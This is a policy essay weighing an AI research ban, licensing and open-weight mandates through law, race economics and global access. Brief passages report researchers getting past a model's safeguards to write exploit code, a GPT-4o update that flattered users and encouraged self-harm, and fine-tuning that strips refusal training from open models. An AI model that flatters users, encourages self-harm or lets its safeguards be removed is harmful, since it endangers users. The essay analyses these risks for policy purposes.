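Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that stopping researchers from finding weaknesses would leave everyone more exposed to attack. This is a strong argument about encryption, because engineers can replace a broken code once they know about it. It applies less well to research that makes AI more capable, because publishing a cheaper way to train a dangerous model doesn't help anyone fix a weakness.

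### Secrecy and free speech

An American law restricting AI research would soon end up in court. Mark and Scher distinguish between classifying research and requiring approval to release a model. They think the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers research papers and training algorithms, because people use them to communicate ideas, but probably doesn't cover weights, which are instructions to a machine. Nobel and colleagues are less sure about weights, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on either question.

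Classifying a paper and then blocking its publication is a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it occurs. Courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional. In the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read that case as requiring the government to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. They doubt that speculative risks from AI would meet that standard, even if the risk is extinction.

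The best precedent for secrecy is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment somebody thinks of it, even in a private laboratory. The government has used the act to block an article only once, in 1979, when a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works. A newspaper then published much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before a higher court could rule, so the law remains largely untested.

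Courts have also ruled against restricting publication, in a case about encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, challenged a rule requiring him to get an export licence before publishing an encryption program. A district court and then an appeals panel agreed that his source code was speech, but the government relaxed its rules before the case could produce a binding decision.

A requirement to get a licence before releasing a model is more likely to survive in court. Mark and Scher call it an administrative prior restraint, which courts allow if the rules are clear, the decision is quick, a judge can review it and the government has to justify a refusal. If safety tests targeted a model's output, such as instructions for making a bioweapon, a court might demand a stronger justification. The government could cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let it ban people from training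 terrorist groups in law, without proof of an imminent attack.

Either policy would need a new law. The Supreme Court now expects Congress to give an agency clear authority before the agency decides questions of major economic or political importance, and no agency has such authority over AI research or frontier models. Even with that authority, each major rule would go through up to 90 days of White House review, one or two months of public comment, and up to 90 more days of review. This could take up to about eight months, and the compute needed to match a given model could halve in that time. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this process.

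A treaty wouldn't remove the free-speech problem, since the Supreme Court has held that treaties cannot override constitutional rights. A ban on running certain experiments would be easier to defend than a ban on describing them, because it restricts what people do with their chips. But the MIRI draft also forbids teaching and publishing banned research. If these were allowed, a method discovered in one country could reach every other.

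### The cost to safety research

Safety researchers often use the same methods as people trying to make AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for giving answers that people prefer, grew partly out of safety research. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Article VIII would almost certainly have restricted the method, because it made a small model far more useful.

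The MIRI draft lets researchers go on studying existing models, so it would most hinder work on new ways of *training* models to be safe. Supporters of a ban want it to end only when researchers have a long record of solving such problems, so if the rules are too strict, the ban will take longer to achieve its purpose.

The controlled category offers a reasonable compromise. Safety researchers could test new training methods in a monitored laboratory and show the results to inspectors before publishing them. But reviewers would make mistakes. Suppose they screen 10,000 projects a year, 100 of them dangerous, and catch 90% of the dangerous ones while wrongly stopping 5% of the others. They would stop 90 dangerous projects and 495 harmless ones, and miss ten dangerous ones. A fast appeals process would help, as would requiring reviewers to explain each refusal.

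Safety research may also help keep the agreement together. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival powers in which secret progress becomes easier as computing power grows. In one example, cooperation can last until about month 19, or until about month 25 if both sides also do matched safety research that each can verify. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the longer cooperation is a reason to treat joint safety work as part of the treaty, not as an exception to it.

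### Licensing can leave publication free

A licence applies to a company or a model, so a regulator can control large training runs and releases while letting anyone publish a paper. Academics could keep checking one another's work, and safety researchers could share a method without having to classify it first. The regulator would also avoid the hardest free-speech cases.

Under licensing, published methods would still make dangerous models cheaper to train, so the regulator would have to keep lowering its compute threshold or switch to capability tests. This would be a bigger problem under a ban. A licensing system tries to examine the most capable models as they appear, but a ban has to stop everyone from reaching a fixed level of capability, and each published improvement puts that level within reach of more people.

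The leading AI companies already keep many of their best methods secret, which has some of the same effect as a research ban. A regulator could require them to protect those methods from theft, along with their model weights. It could also limit how companies use AI to do AI research, which is the aim of Amodei's proposed waiting period. But if an academic discovered a cheap way to train a dangerous model, licensing would give the regulator no power to stop them from publishing it. The government would have to go to court and meet the same test as it would under a ban.

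## What each option does to the profit motive

A rule is easier to enforce when fewer people gain by breaking it, and the gain for frontier companies is mostly money. The company with the best model can charge for something nobody else sells, but if it causes a disaster by rushing, everyone bears the harm.

### Why companies race

Suppose three equally matched companies compete for a market that will bring the winner $3 billion in profit. Each has a one-in-three chance, so its expected profit is $1 billion. One company can raise its chance to one in two by cutting short its safety tests, which adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that ruins all three. Its expected profit rises to 0.99 × 0.5 × $3 billion, or about $1.49 billion. The added risk reduces that company's expected profit by only $15 million, because it doesn't pay for anyone else's losses. If the other two do the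 same, each company is back to a one-in-three chance, the chance of disaster has risen by three percentage points, and all three are slightly worse off than if nobody had hurried.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed this kind of race in *Racing to the precipice* (2016) and found that extra teams, and more hostility between teams, can make a disaster more likely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds some experimental evidence. Participants could take unsafe actions that paid more and moved them ahead faster, but made a setback more likely if they won. Falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe actions.

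Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate two causes of racing: the prize for being first, and the fact that each laboratory bears only part of the danger it creates. In Gan's model, a laboratory accepts another month of delay only if this cuts the cumulative hazard (close to the probability of catastrophe when that is small) by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

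where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. With three laboratories and Gan's values of 0.0025 for r, 0.075 for κ and 0.5 for π, the delay has to cut the hazard by about 0.083. Under a common rule that maximised the laboratories' joint profits, a cut of 0.0025 would be enough.

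The racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Under the common rule they take 69 months, with a 6% chance. These figures aren't forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario and chose κ to make the laboratories race at that speed. On these assumptions, the prize is a large part of the problem whether Gan removes it before the other cause, when it accounts for 91% of the extra risk, or after, when it accounts for 39%.

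The prospect of losing profits in a disaster can also restrain companies. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that would both lose all future profits if a disaster occurred. When the danger is low, they race. At intermediate levels they may either race or restrain each other, and at high levels only restraint is stable. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while, which is an argument for the inspections that licensing would bring. In *Racing to the precipice*, risk instead rises as teams learn more about one another, but those teams decide once and can't react to a rival's moves. Real companies can, so Fudenberg and Koh's result seems the better guide here.

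### A hypothetical $2 billion model

In a hypothetical example, a model costs $2 billion to train. Before training costs, it earns $5 billion if the developer keeps it exclusive and $1.5 billion if the developer must release it. A licence costs $0.2 billion but deters some rivals, so a licensed model earns $6 billion.

| Rule | Earnings ($bn) | Costs ($bn) | Profit ($bn) | Does the company build it? |
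|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| Licence | 6 | 2.2 | 3.8 | Yes |
| Open-source mandate | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 | No |
| International prohibition | 0 | 0 | 0 | No, it is illegal |

The mandate and the ban both stop this project, but the mandate does so only because the project would lose money. If the model cost $1.4 billion to train, the company could make a small profit and would go ahead. A mandate discourages expensive models, whether or not they are dangerous. A cheap model that helped people make weapons would still be worth building, and the company would have to publish it unless the law made an exception.

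The developer would break even on the $2 billion project by keeping the model closed for about seven weeks, assuming the model's earnings are spread evenly over a year.

The licence looks best for the company because the example assumes the regulator always approves. Suppose it approves with probability q, and decides only after training. The expected profit is then 6q − 2.2 billion dollars. The company would prefer no rule unless q was above 87%, and it wouldn't start the project under a licence if q was below 37%. If the regulator decides before training, a refusal costs the company only the $0.2 billion, and the project is worth attempting when q is as low as 5%. A late decision therefore discourages companies from building models they doubt will pass, which is a safety benefit. But it also makes them more desperate to pass once they have spent the money.

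If the licence deters nobody, the model earns $5 billion and the profit falls to $2.8 billion, slightly less than with no rule. The ranking changes more for a small company. If every figure except the cost of the licence is divided by 20, an unregulated model makes a profit of $150 million and a licensed one breaks even.

Exclusive revenue is also less secure than it appears in the table. Rivals can train models on a closed model's answers, a technique that Microsoft and the other signatories of July's open-weights letter defend as a normal part of development. If copying reduced this revenue below $2 billion, the company wouldn't build the model even without a rule.

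### Why companies give weights away

Some companies make their money on products that free models help them sell, as Nvidia does with chips. *Nvidia’s $6b open-weight push highlights China’s AI pressure* (Tao, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia plans to develop an open-weight model using technology from the start-up Poolside. Nvidia is paying $6 billion for the technology and taking on over 100 Poolside engineers. In the hypothetical example, a chip company would earn as much from open release as from a licence if the free model added $4.3 billion to its chip profits.

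Alibaba's open models bring customers to its cloud service, according to the Chinese trade article *为什么说开放权重是AI创新的引擎？* (李, 2026). Meta wanted to avoid depending on another company for AI as it had depended on Apple for access to phones. Meta also sells advertising, and Mark Zuckerberg said in 2024 that releasing its Llama models "doesn’t undercut our revenue" the way it would for companies that sell access (Fortune, 2025). None of the first 25 signatories of the open-weights letter sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. OpenAI and Google signed later, but the letter does not require its signatories to publish anything.

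Release can also weaken rivals, because a good free model limits what they can charge. This is most attractive to a company that is behind. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models teams that each care about their position relative to their best competitor. A team that publishes gets outside help, such as bug fixes and easier recruitment, but its competitors learn from what it publishes. Suppose this help is worth three units of progress to the team that publishes. A team far behind might give the leader only one unit by publishing, so it closes the gap by two. If the leader publishes, it gains three units, but the second-placed team might gain five, which shrinks the lead by two.

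Meta's behaviour fits this quite well. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that the company's return to openness in August may have been meant to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Meta promised at the time to open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. It published the weights in October (Meta, 2026, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*). By then it had launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it wants to keep proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

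A company that publishes its models voluntarily can choose which to release, when and on what terms. For instance, Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement with any firm that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue. A mandate would remove most of these choices, as well as the chance to undercut a closed rival, since the rival would have to publish too. The success of voluntary release is therefore poor evidence that companies could afford a mandate, particularly those that sell little except access to their models. Development might shift towards companies that sell chips, cloud services or advertising, which are already among the largest in the world.

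### Penalties for staying closed

A government could also make closed models more expensive without forbidding them, much as the EU does by exempting some open models from paperwork. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer et al., 2025) treats a rule like this as a game between two players. A "generalist" builds a general-purpose model and chooses how open to make it, on a scale from 0 (no release) to 1 (every component public, with no limits on use). A "specialist" adapts the model to a particular job, and the more open the model is, the less this costs. They bargain over the revenue, and each tries to maximise its own payoff. More openness reduces the generalist's sales, but it also lowers its hosting costs and improves its reputation.

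The regulator sets a standard of openness, θ, and a penalty, p, for models below it. The generalist keeps its model fully closed if

p < θ[(δ − ε − c)α₁ + α₀]

where δ is its share of the revenue from a closed model, ε is the reputational gain from an open one, c is the cost of hosting, α₀ is the model's performance before adaptation and α₁ its performance afterwards. For simplicity, revenue equals α₁.

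If the standard is strict but the penalty is small, the developer pays the penalty and keeps the model closed, which leaves both the developer and the specialist poorer. If the standard and the penalty are both very high, the developer withdraws the model. Between these extremes, a suitable rule can make both better off when the model is weak, because the specialist improves it a lot, but when the model is strong, openness mostly moves money from the developer to the specialist.

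In the $2 billion example, no fine would lead the company to build the model and release it. With a fine of less than $3 billion, the company would build the model, keep it closed and pay. With a larger fine, it wouldn't build the model, because it would lose $0.5 billion even if it released it. A fine could lead to release only if the company had already trained the model. The $2 billion would then already be spent, so a fine above $3.5 billion would make release the better choice.

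Qiu and colleagues probably overstate the penalty needed, because they assume that opening a model completely costs α₀, about as much as the unadapted model could earn. For a model that earns 1 and hardly improves with adaptation, with δ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, free hosting and a standard of 0.5, the penalty has to reach 0.9, and 0.5 of this comes from the assumed cost of opening. Uploading weights costs almost nothing, though documentation and safety work cost more. The game also has only one developer and leaves out safety risks, so it can't show whether openness makes companies race.

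### Does openness speed up a race or slow it down?

Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argues that openness would make the final stages of a race closer. If everyone has the same code and methods, only computing power and data separate the competitors. The leader might then be unable to delay for safety work, or use a safe design that ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, without losing its lead.

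Bostrom also expects openness to bring more teams close to the front, which makes it more likely that one will proceed without safeguards. If each team has an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three teams and 88% with twenty.

Gan reaches the opposite conclusion about an ideal form of openness, in which every laboratory publishes its findings immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, so hurrying doesn't improve its chance of winning the prize. Each laboratory's work also speeds up all the others and adds to a danger they share. The laboratories therefore slow down to the pace of the common rule.

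They disagree because in Bostrom's race one laboratory can still win, and it might need to add only one last idea to what everyone knows. In Gan's version, all the laboratories finish together and one gets the prize by chance. A duty to publish finished weights looks closer to Bostrom's case, since a company could keep its research private and profit from its lead until the release date. Gan accepts that late releases, private research and foreign rivals would all weaken the result. Bostrom's argument is therefore the better guide to a mandate that one country adopts without a ban.

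Gan's result also has a drawback, because openness slows the race by leaving little incentive to invest. Under the common rule, laboratories use 0.06% of their computing power to make AI more capable, compared with 50% when they race.

### Who would pay for useful models?

That would be welcome for dangerous frontier models, but a mandate would also cover models that governments want people to build. A free model could be worth far more than $2 billion to the public, and the company in the example still wouldn't train it. Economists have long argued that monopoly profits make existing products more expensive but fund the development of new ones.

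Bostrom thinks it is unclear whether an openness rule would speed up or slow down progress overall. Teams would waste less time repeating one another's work. Some companies would still do research to keep up with the field, or to profit in the weeks before others copied them, and researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations. These incentives seem strong enough to sustain work on small models and new methods, but I doubt they would replace billions of dollars in sales.

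The government could make the hypothetical project worthwhile with a grant of slightly more than $0.5 billion, without having to pay the whole $2 billion. But the company would have an incentive to exaggerate its costs, and officials would have to decide which models deserved a grant.

Public funding is much more practical under a ban, because the permitted models are smaller. At the prices used earlier, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, so $1 billion would pay for about 70 such runs. Experiments and salaries would make each model several times more expensive, but many governments could still afford a few a year. Replacing private investment in today's frontier models would cost far more, and a government that paid for them might want to keep them for itself.

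Governments could also subsidise the use of models. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), by Fasheng Xu and colleagues, a small subsidy for a company that adapts and runs a model can benefit that company, competing developers and consumers, at taxpayers' expense. Developers would respond by changing their prices and how open their models are, so the subsidy might achieve less than officials expected.

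### Profits that a licence protects

The licence in the example is worth $0.8 billion more to the company than having no rule, so the company could spend almost that much lobbying for it and still gain. It could spend up to $3 billion to prevent an open-source mandate. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of intervention already warn that it may protect established firms' profits.

OpenAI and Anthropic are among the American laboratories lobbying Washington to shut out Chinese open models, according to Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, points out that the leading sellers of closed models would gain most from a crackdown. A licence with conditions that no open-weight developer could meet would benefit them in much the same way. Financial interest doesn't prove that the safety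 concerns are insincere, and OpenAI later signed the letter against premature restrictions.

Fewer competitors might make the race safer. In Gan's main calculation, two laboratories race more slowly than three, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53%. But a licence may also make the prize bigger. In another version of Gan's calculation, where the danger from each laboratory doesn't depend on how many there are, a prize one-third larger is enough to make two laboratories race as fast as three would for the original prize.

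A regulator could take back some of the protected profit. Raising the cost of the licence to $1 billion would return the company's profit to $3 billion, but it would also keep out more newcomers. A tax on the profits of licensed companies would be better, because a newcomer would pay nothing until it made a profit.

### What a ban leaves in place

A ban does the most to remove the profit motive, because a company can't openly sell a model that was illegal to train. It could still use a secret model to trade shares or speed up its own research, but few investors would put $2 billion into a project if they might go to prison for it.

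Governments don't need customers, so a defence ministry that expected a decisive military advantage might spend the $2 billion without earning anything back. Only a treaty that other states could verify and enforce would give it a reason to stop. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the US and China, in which case the two governments would restrain each other only if they believed the danger was high enough.

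Ending the commercial race would still make a military one harder to fund. Private investors now pay for most of the chips, data centres and research that a government could draw on, and without those investors it would have to pay for them itself. At first, however, equipment and staff might be unusually cheap for a secret programme, because the ban would leave companies with chips they couldn't use and researchers they no longer needed.

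## Who gets access to AI, and who holds power over it

A nurse with a free chatbot account has access to AI in one sense, but can't change the model, earns nothing from it and has no influence over what it refuses to do. "Equal access" covers at least five things, and a policy can improve one while making another worse:

| Part of access | International prohibition | Licensing | Open-source mandate |
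|---|---|---|---|
| Using a model | Existing models stay, but better ones don't arrive | Wide, though a government can cut people off | Wide, and nobody can take back a downloaded copy |
| Modifying one | Open models only, with limits on further training | Only as far as the developer allows | Anyone with some skill and a little hardware |
| Building one | Small models for everyone, frontier models for nobody | Firms that can pay for both the training and the approval | Legal for everyone, but few can afford it |
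| Sharing the income | Owners of existing closed models keep theirs | Mostly licensed firms | Mostly chip makers, cloud companies and firms that build on free models |
| A say in the rules | Depends on who votes under the treaty | The licensing country, and whoever lobbies it | Users control their own copies, but the developer shapes the next model |

None of the three shares the income widely. Governments would have to do that through taxes, whichever option they chose.

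### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the best-known attempt to get most of the world to give up a technology that a few countries already have. It recognises as nuclear powers the five countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, such as power stations and medical isotopes, and the five nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament.

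The restraint has held up fairly well. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty's five nuclear powers have been slower to keep their side of the agreement. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,000, but all five still have arsenals. In 2026 the treaty's 191 parties failed to agree on an outcome for the third review conference in a row (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). The immediate cause was a dispute between the US and Iran, but the Arms Control Association also blames the five nuclear powers for the lack of new steps on disarmament (*States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief,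 warned them not to assume that other countries would keep their promises regardless.

An AI treaty could be fairer than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would accept the same training limits as everyone else. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting other countries with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) proposes technical support for countries that sign and export controls on advanced chips for those that don't. Technical support is a modest reward compared with a nuclear power station. A government thinking of joining should probably ask for the treaty to guarantee a fixed amount of computing time, since the history of disarmament suggests that powerful countries are slow to keep vague promises.

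### Would a ban protect today's leaders?

A ban would protect the best existing closed models from new competitors, and a more effective ban would protect them for longer. If an American company owned a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 60 times the MIRI limit, nobody else could legally match it until better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 60, or about six halvings. If the compute needed halved every eight months, that would take about four years. But the draft also restricts research, and if this slowed progress to one halving every seven years, it would take about 41 years.

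The size of the advantage that a prohibition would freeze in place depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones when it is signed. If they were only three months behind, every country could download a model nearly as good as the best product on sale, and the advantage would be small. It would be larger if companies had much stronger models that they had never released.

Scher and colleagues argue that power would be far less equal without a ban. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they think one to ten people could end up in control. This is a strong reply to anyone who opposes a ban because it concentrates power. It assumes that somebody could control the system, which supporters of a ban generally doubt. But whether a few people controlled it or nobody did, everyone else would be worse off than under a ban that froze the current ranking of chatbots.

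Control over exceptions is a more serious problem. If Brazil's health ministry wanted to train a diagnostic model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it would need an exception from the treaty's technical body, and either the United States or China could veto it. The veto clause doesn't require a reason, so either country could use its veto because of a trade dispute. The two superpowers can bargain with each other, since each will want exceptions of its own, but Brazil has little to offer them. The Executive Council may invite other countries to its debates, but it chooses which ones, and they can't vote. The Council's members pay the regular budget, which spares poorer countries the cost but also leaves them with less leverage.

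A rule that blocked an exception only if both the United States and China objected would be fairer to Brazil. The two governments might not accept it, because each would worry about exceptions for the other's allies.

### Licences and radio spectrum

Tom Wheeler chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), Wheeler argues that those licences came to protect the businesses that held them. Officials had hoped that broadcast licences would promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. But the licences made companies rich, and the companies used the political influence that came with wealth to weaken their obligations. Until 1996, for example, no company could own more than 40 radio stations nationwide. Congress removed the limit, and within a few years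 one company, Clear Channel, had about 1,200.

One weakness of the comparison with broadcast licensing is that frequencies are scarce. Two stations can't broadcast on the same frequency in the same town, so licensing one excludes the other. An AI regulator could license every developer that met its standards. Any exclusion would come from the cost and delay of getting approval, and a government can reduce both.

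Wheeler recognises that AI isn't scarce in this way but concludes instead that open models will make licences easy to evade. The FCC once shut down a pirate radio station consisting of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Inspectors can find such a station by following its signal, but someone running a downloaded model at home doesn't broadcast anything. This is a fair objection to licensing, but it is hard to reconcile with the worry about monopoly. If free models are good enough to make a licence pointless, the licence can't be worth much to the companies that hold it. Both worries make sense only if licensed firms dominate the most advanced uses and open models serve the rest, which is roughly how the market looks now.

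Supporters of licensing reply that the obligations can apply only to the largest developers, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed. This would protect most small firms, but licensing could still keep the frontier market concentrated. The usual measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares, and American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Five frontier companies with equal shares would score 2,000 (5 × 20²) even without licensing. If the cost of approval kept out a sixth company of equal size, the score would stay at 2,000 instead of falling to about 1,670.

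Licensing could therefore prolong the concentration that the price of computing power has already created. Wheeler's point about politics also still holds despite the reply. Five rich companies regulated by one agency will work hard to influence it, and exempting everyone else leaves them with fewer opponents.

Wheeler would prefer a dedicated agency that enforced standards for AI's effects, regardless of who made the model. The FCC does this for anything that emits radio waves, including toys. This approach is sensible for fraud or discrimination, which officials can punish after they occur, but it does much less to address a model whose first serious failure could be a catastrophe.

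### Two models go offline

In June 2026 the United States showed how much power a government can have over who uses an AI model. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

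AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) describes the order as the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic later learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from Moonshot. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but if it is right, the order took two American models off the market while the same ability remained available in a Chinese one.

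On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored general access the next day.

The order was an export control, and a good licensing law would work differently. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the law to set out a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". That would help American companies more than a hospital in Nairobi or Seoul, which has no say in American elections and might have no right to be heard before losing a service it depends on. The power to withdraw a model quickly is one of the main safety advantages of licensing, but foreign customers have to trust another country's government to use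 it well.

### What a download gives a poorer country

Free closed chatbots may do more than open weights to help people in poor countries *use* AI, because users need only a phone and a connection. Downloading the weights becomes valuable when people want to change the model, keep their data at home, or make sure nobody can cut them off.

Adapting an existing model can cost very little. Suppose a university wants to adapt an open model with 8 billion parameters to a local language, using 1 billion tokens of text. By the rule C = 6ND, where compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, this takes 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 34 hours on one H100 at 40% of full speed. At $2 an hour, renting the chip would cost less than $70. A compressed version of the adapted model would run on an ordinary laptop.

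Training text and skilled people are harder to get. Many African languages don't have a billion tokens of digitised writing, and someone has to clean the text that exists and check the model's answers. Engineers who can do this well can earn far more abroad. Models often split text in languages such as Burmese or Amharic into several times as many tokens as English, so the same answer takes more computing power.

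Larger models also need expensive hardware. Renting the 18 H100s needed to hold Kimi K3's weights would cost about $315,000 a year. A health ministry or a large company could afford that and share the machine among many users, but a village clinic couldn't. Training a frontier model from scratch costs far more, about $83 million for the main run in the earlier example. Open release therefore narrows the gap in who can modify AI much more than the gap in who can build it.

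### American companies on Chinese models

The clearest evidence that companies want this kind of access comes from a rich country, the United States. Two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, spent seven months investigating why American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models. They published a joint report on 20 November 2026 through the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China. The companies were adopting the models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American systems.

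Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the US, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The models help with about 80,000 guest and host exchanges a day and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid the developers anything. Much of the financial benefit of Alibaba's work has gone to an American holiday-rental business. This is a clear case of open release sharing income, though perhaps not with the recipients its supporters had in mind.

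The chairmen see the start of a dependence like the one on Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later created a $5 billion programme to replace. They point out that new licences require some large users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's best models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

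The Huawei comparison seems to overstate China's control. China can't switch off a model on Airbnb's servers, and running it there greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. Six months of engineering is an inconvenience, but Airbnb and DoorDash could keep using the old model in the meantime, whereas Anthropic's customers lost access in June without notice. There are better reasons for caution. A company that relies on free models depends on somebody continuing to release them. The chairmen also warn that a model may carry behaviour from its training that ordinary tests miss, and that people can rename and adapt it until nobody knows where it came from.

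China may benefit from open models even when nobody pays for them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* argues that cheap open models spread AI through China's factories and robots, which produce real-world data for improving the next models. Countries with few factories will benefit less from the same models.

The chairmen's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme, a record of which models a product contains, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). A good American alternative would give companies more choice. Restrictions alone would leave them choosing between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, a choice that *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on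 China, 2026) says they shouldn't face.

### Could middle powers build their own?

Countries outside the US and China have reason to worry about relying on either for AI. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) write that these countries will be dependent if they adopt foreign systems and weak if they don't. They put the US share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. (Adrien Abecassis of the Paris Peace Forum is not the David Abecassis who helped write the MIRI draft.)

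Open models only partly solve their problem. Some licences forbid particular uses. Meta's Llama licence, for example, forbids most military use. Abecassis and colleagues also expect security agencies in the leading countries to oppose the release of the strongest models. Such opposition would widen the gap between open and closed systems.

One proposal is for middle powers to pool their chips, researchers and data to build frontier models together, somewhat as European countries did with Airbus. Unlike MAGIC, which would replace the American and Chinese laboratories, the project would compete with them. The economic argument is that training costs the same however many people use the model. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion by 2028. That is more than $1,100 per person if the Netherlands pays alone, but about $46 per person if the whole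 EU shares the cost.

The talent is less scarce than it looks. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the US and China. But that count includes people who moved to California long ago, and a project would have to persuade them to come back.

Chips are the biggest obstacle. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, or at least half a million in total. By the blueprint's count, the US had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s in October 2025. If American capacity doubles every nine months, it will reach about 6.9 million by October 2027. The five sites would then have about 7% as much, or 18% if each new chip did the work of two and a half H100s. This would be plenty to train a model of today's size, which needs about 20,000 H100s for three months, but it probably wouldn't be enough to keep up with companies that also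 run thousands of experiments.

Abecassis and colleagues don't think the project has to match American spending. They cite DeepSeek and Mistral, which got fairly close to the frontier while spending less, and suggest the project specialise in reliable systems for industries that can't tolerate errors. A reliable model that no foreign government could withdraw might well be worth the money, even if it were slightly behind the frontier.

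The project would also add another competitor to the race, and its frontier models would be illegal under the MIRI limits. It could still improve its members' position in treaty negotiations. Scher and colleagues expect that the Executive Council might admit countries with particular leverage over AI development, and a working frontier programme would provide some of that leverage. The treaty could therefore encourage countries to start the frontier development it is meant to stop, as a way to get a vote.

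## Can open release be combined with a ban or a licence?

The combined proposal would ban frontier development and require developers to publish every permitted model. The law would limit a model only until its training ended, which is a risk because people can change a published model substantially after that.

### After publication

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then its main chatbot model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company went back to the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. A website can stop hosting a model, which makes it harder to find, but the copies people already have keep working.

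Users can avoid or remove the safeguards on an open model. Developers of closed models filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and ban some users, but anyone running the weights on their own machine can skip these measures. Developers can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but Casper and colleagues note that enough further training can undo this in any model. People have already modified thousands of open text models to undo their refusal training.

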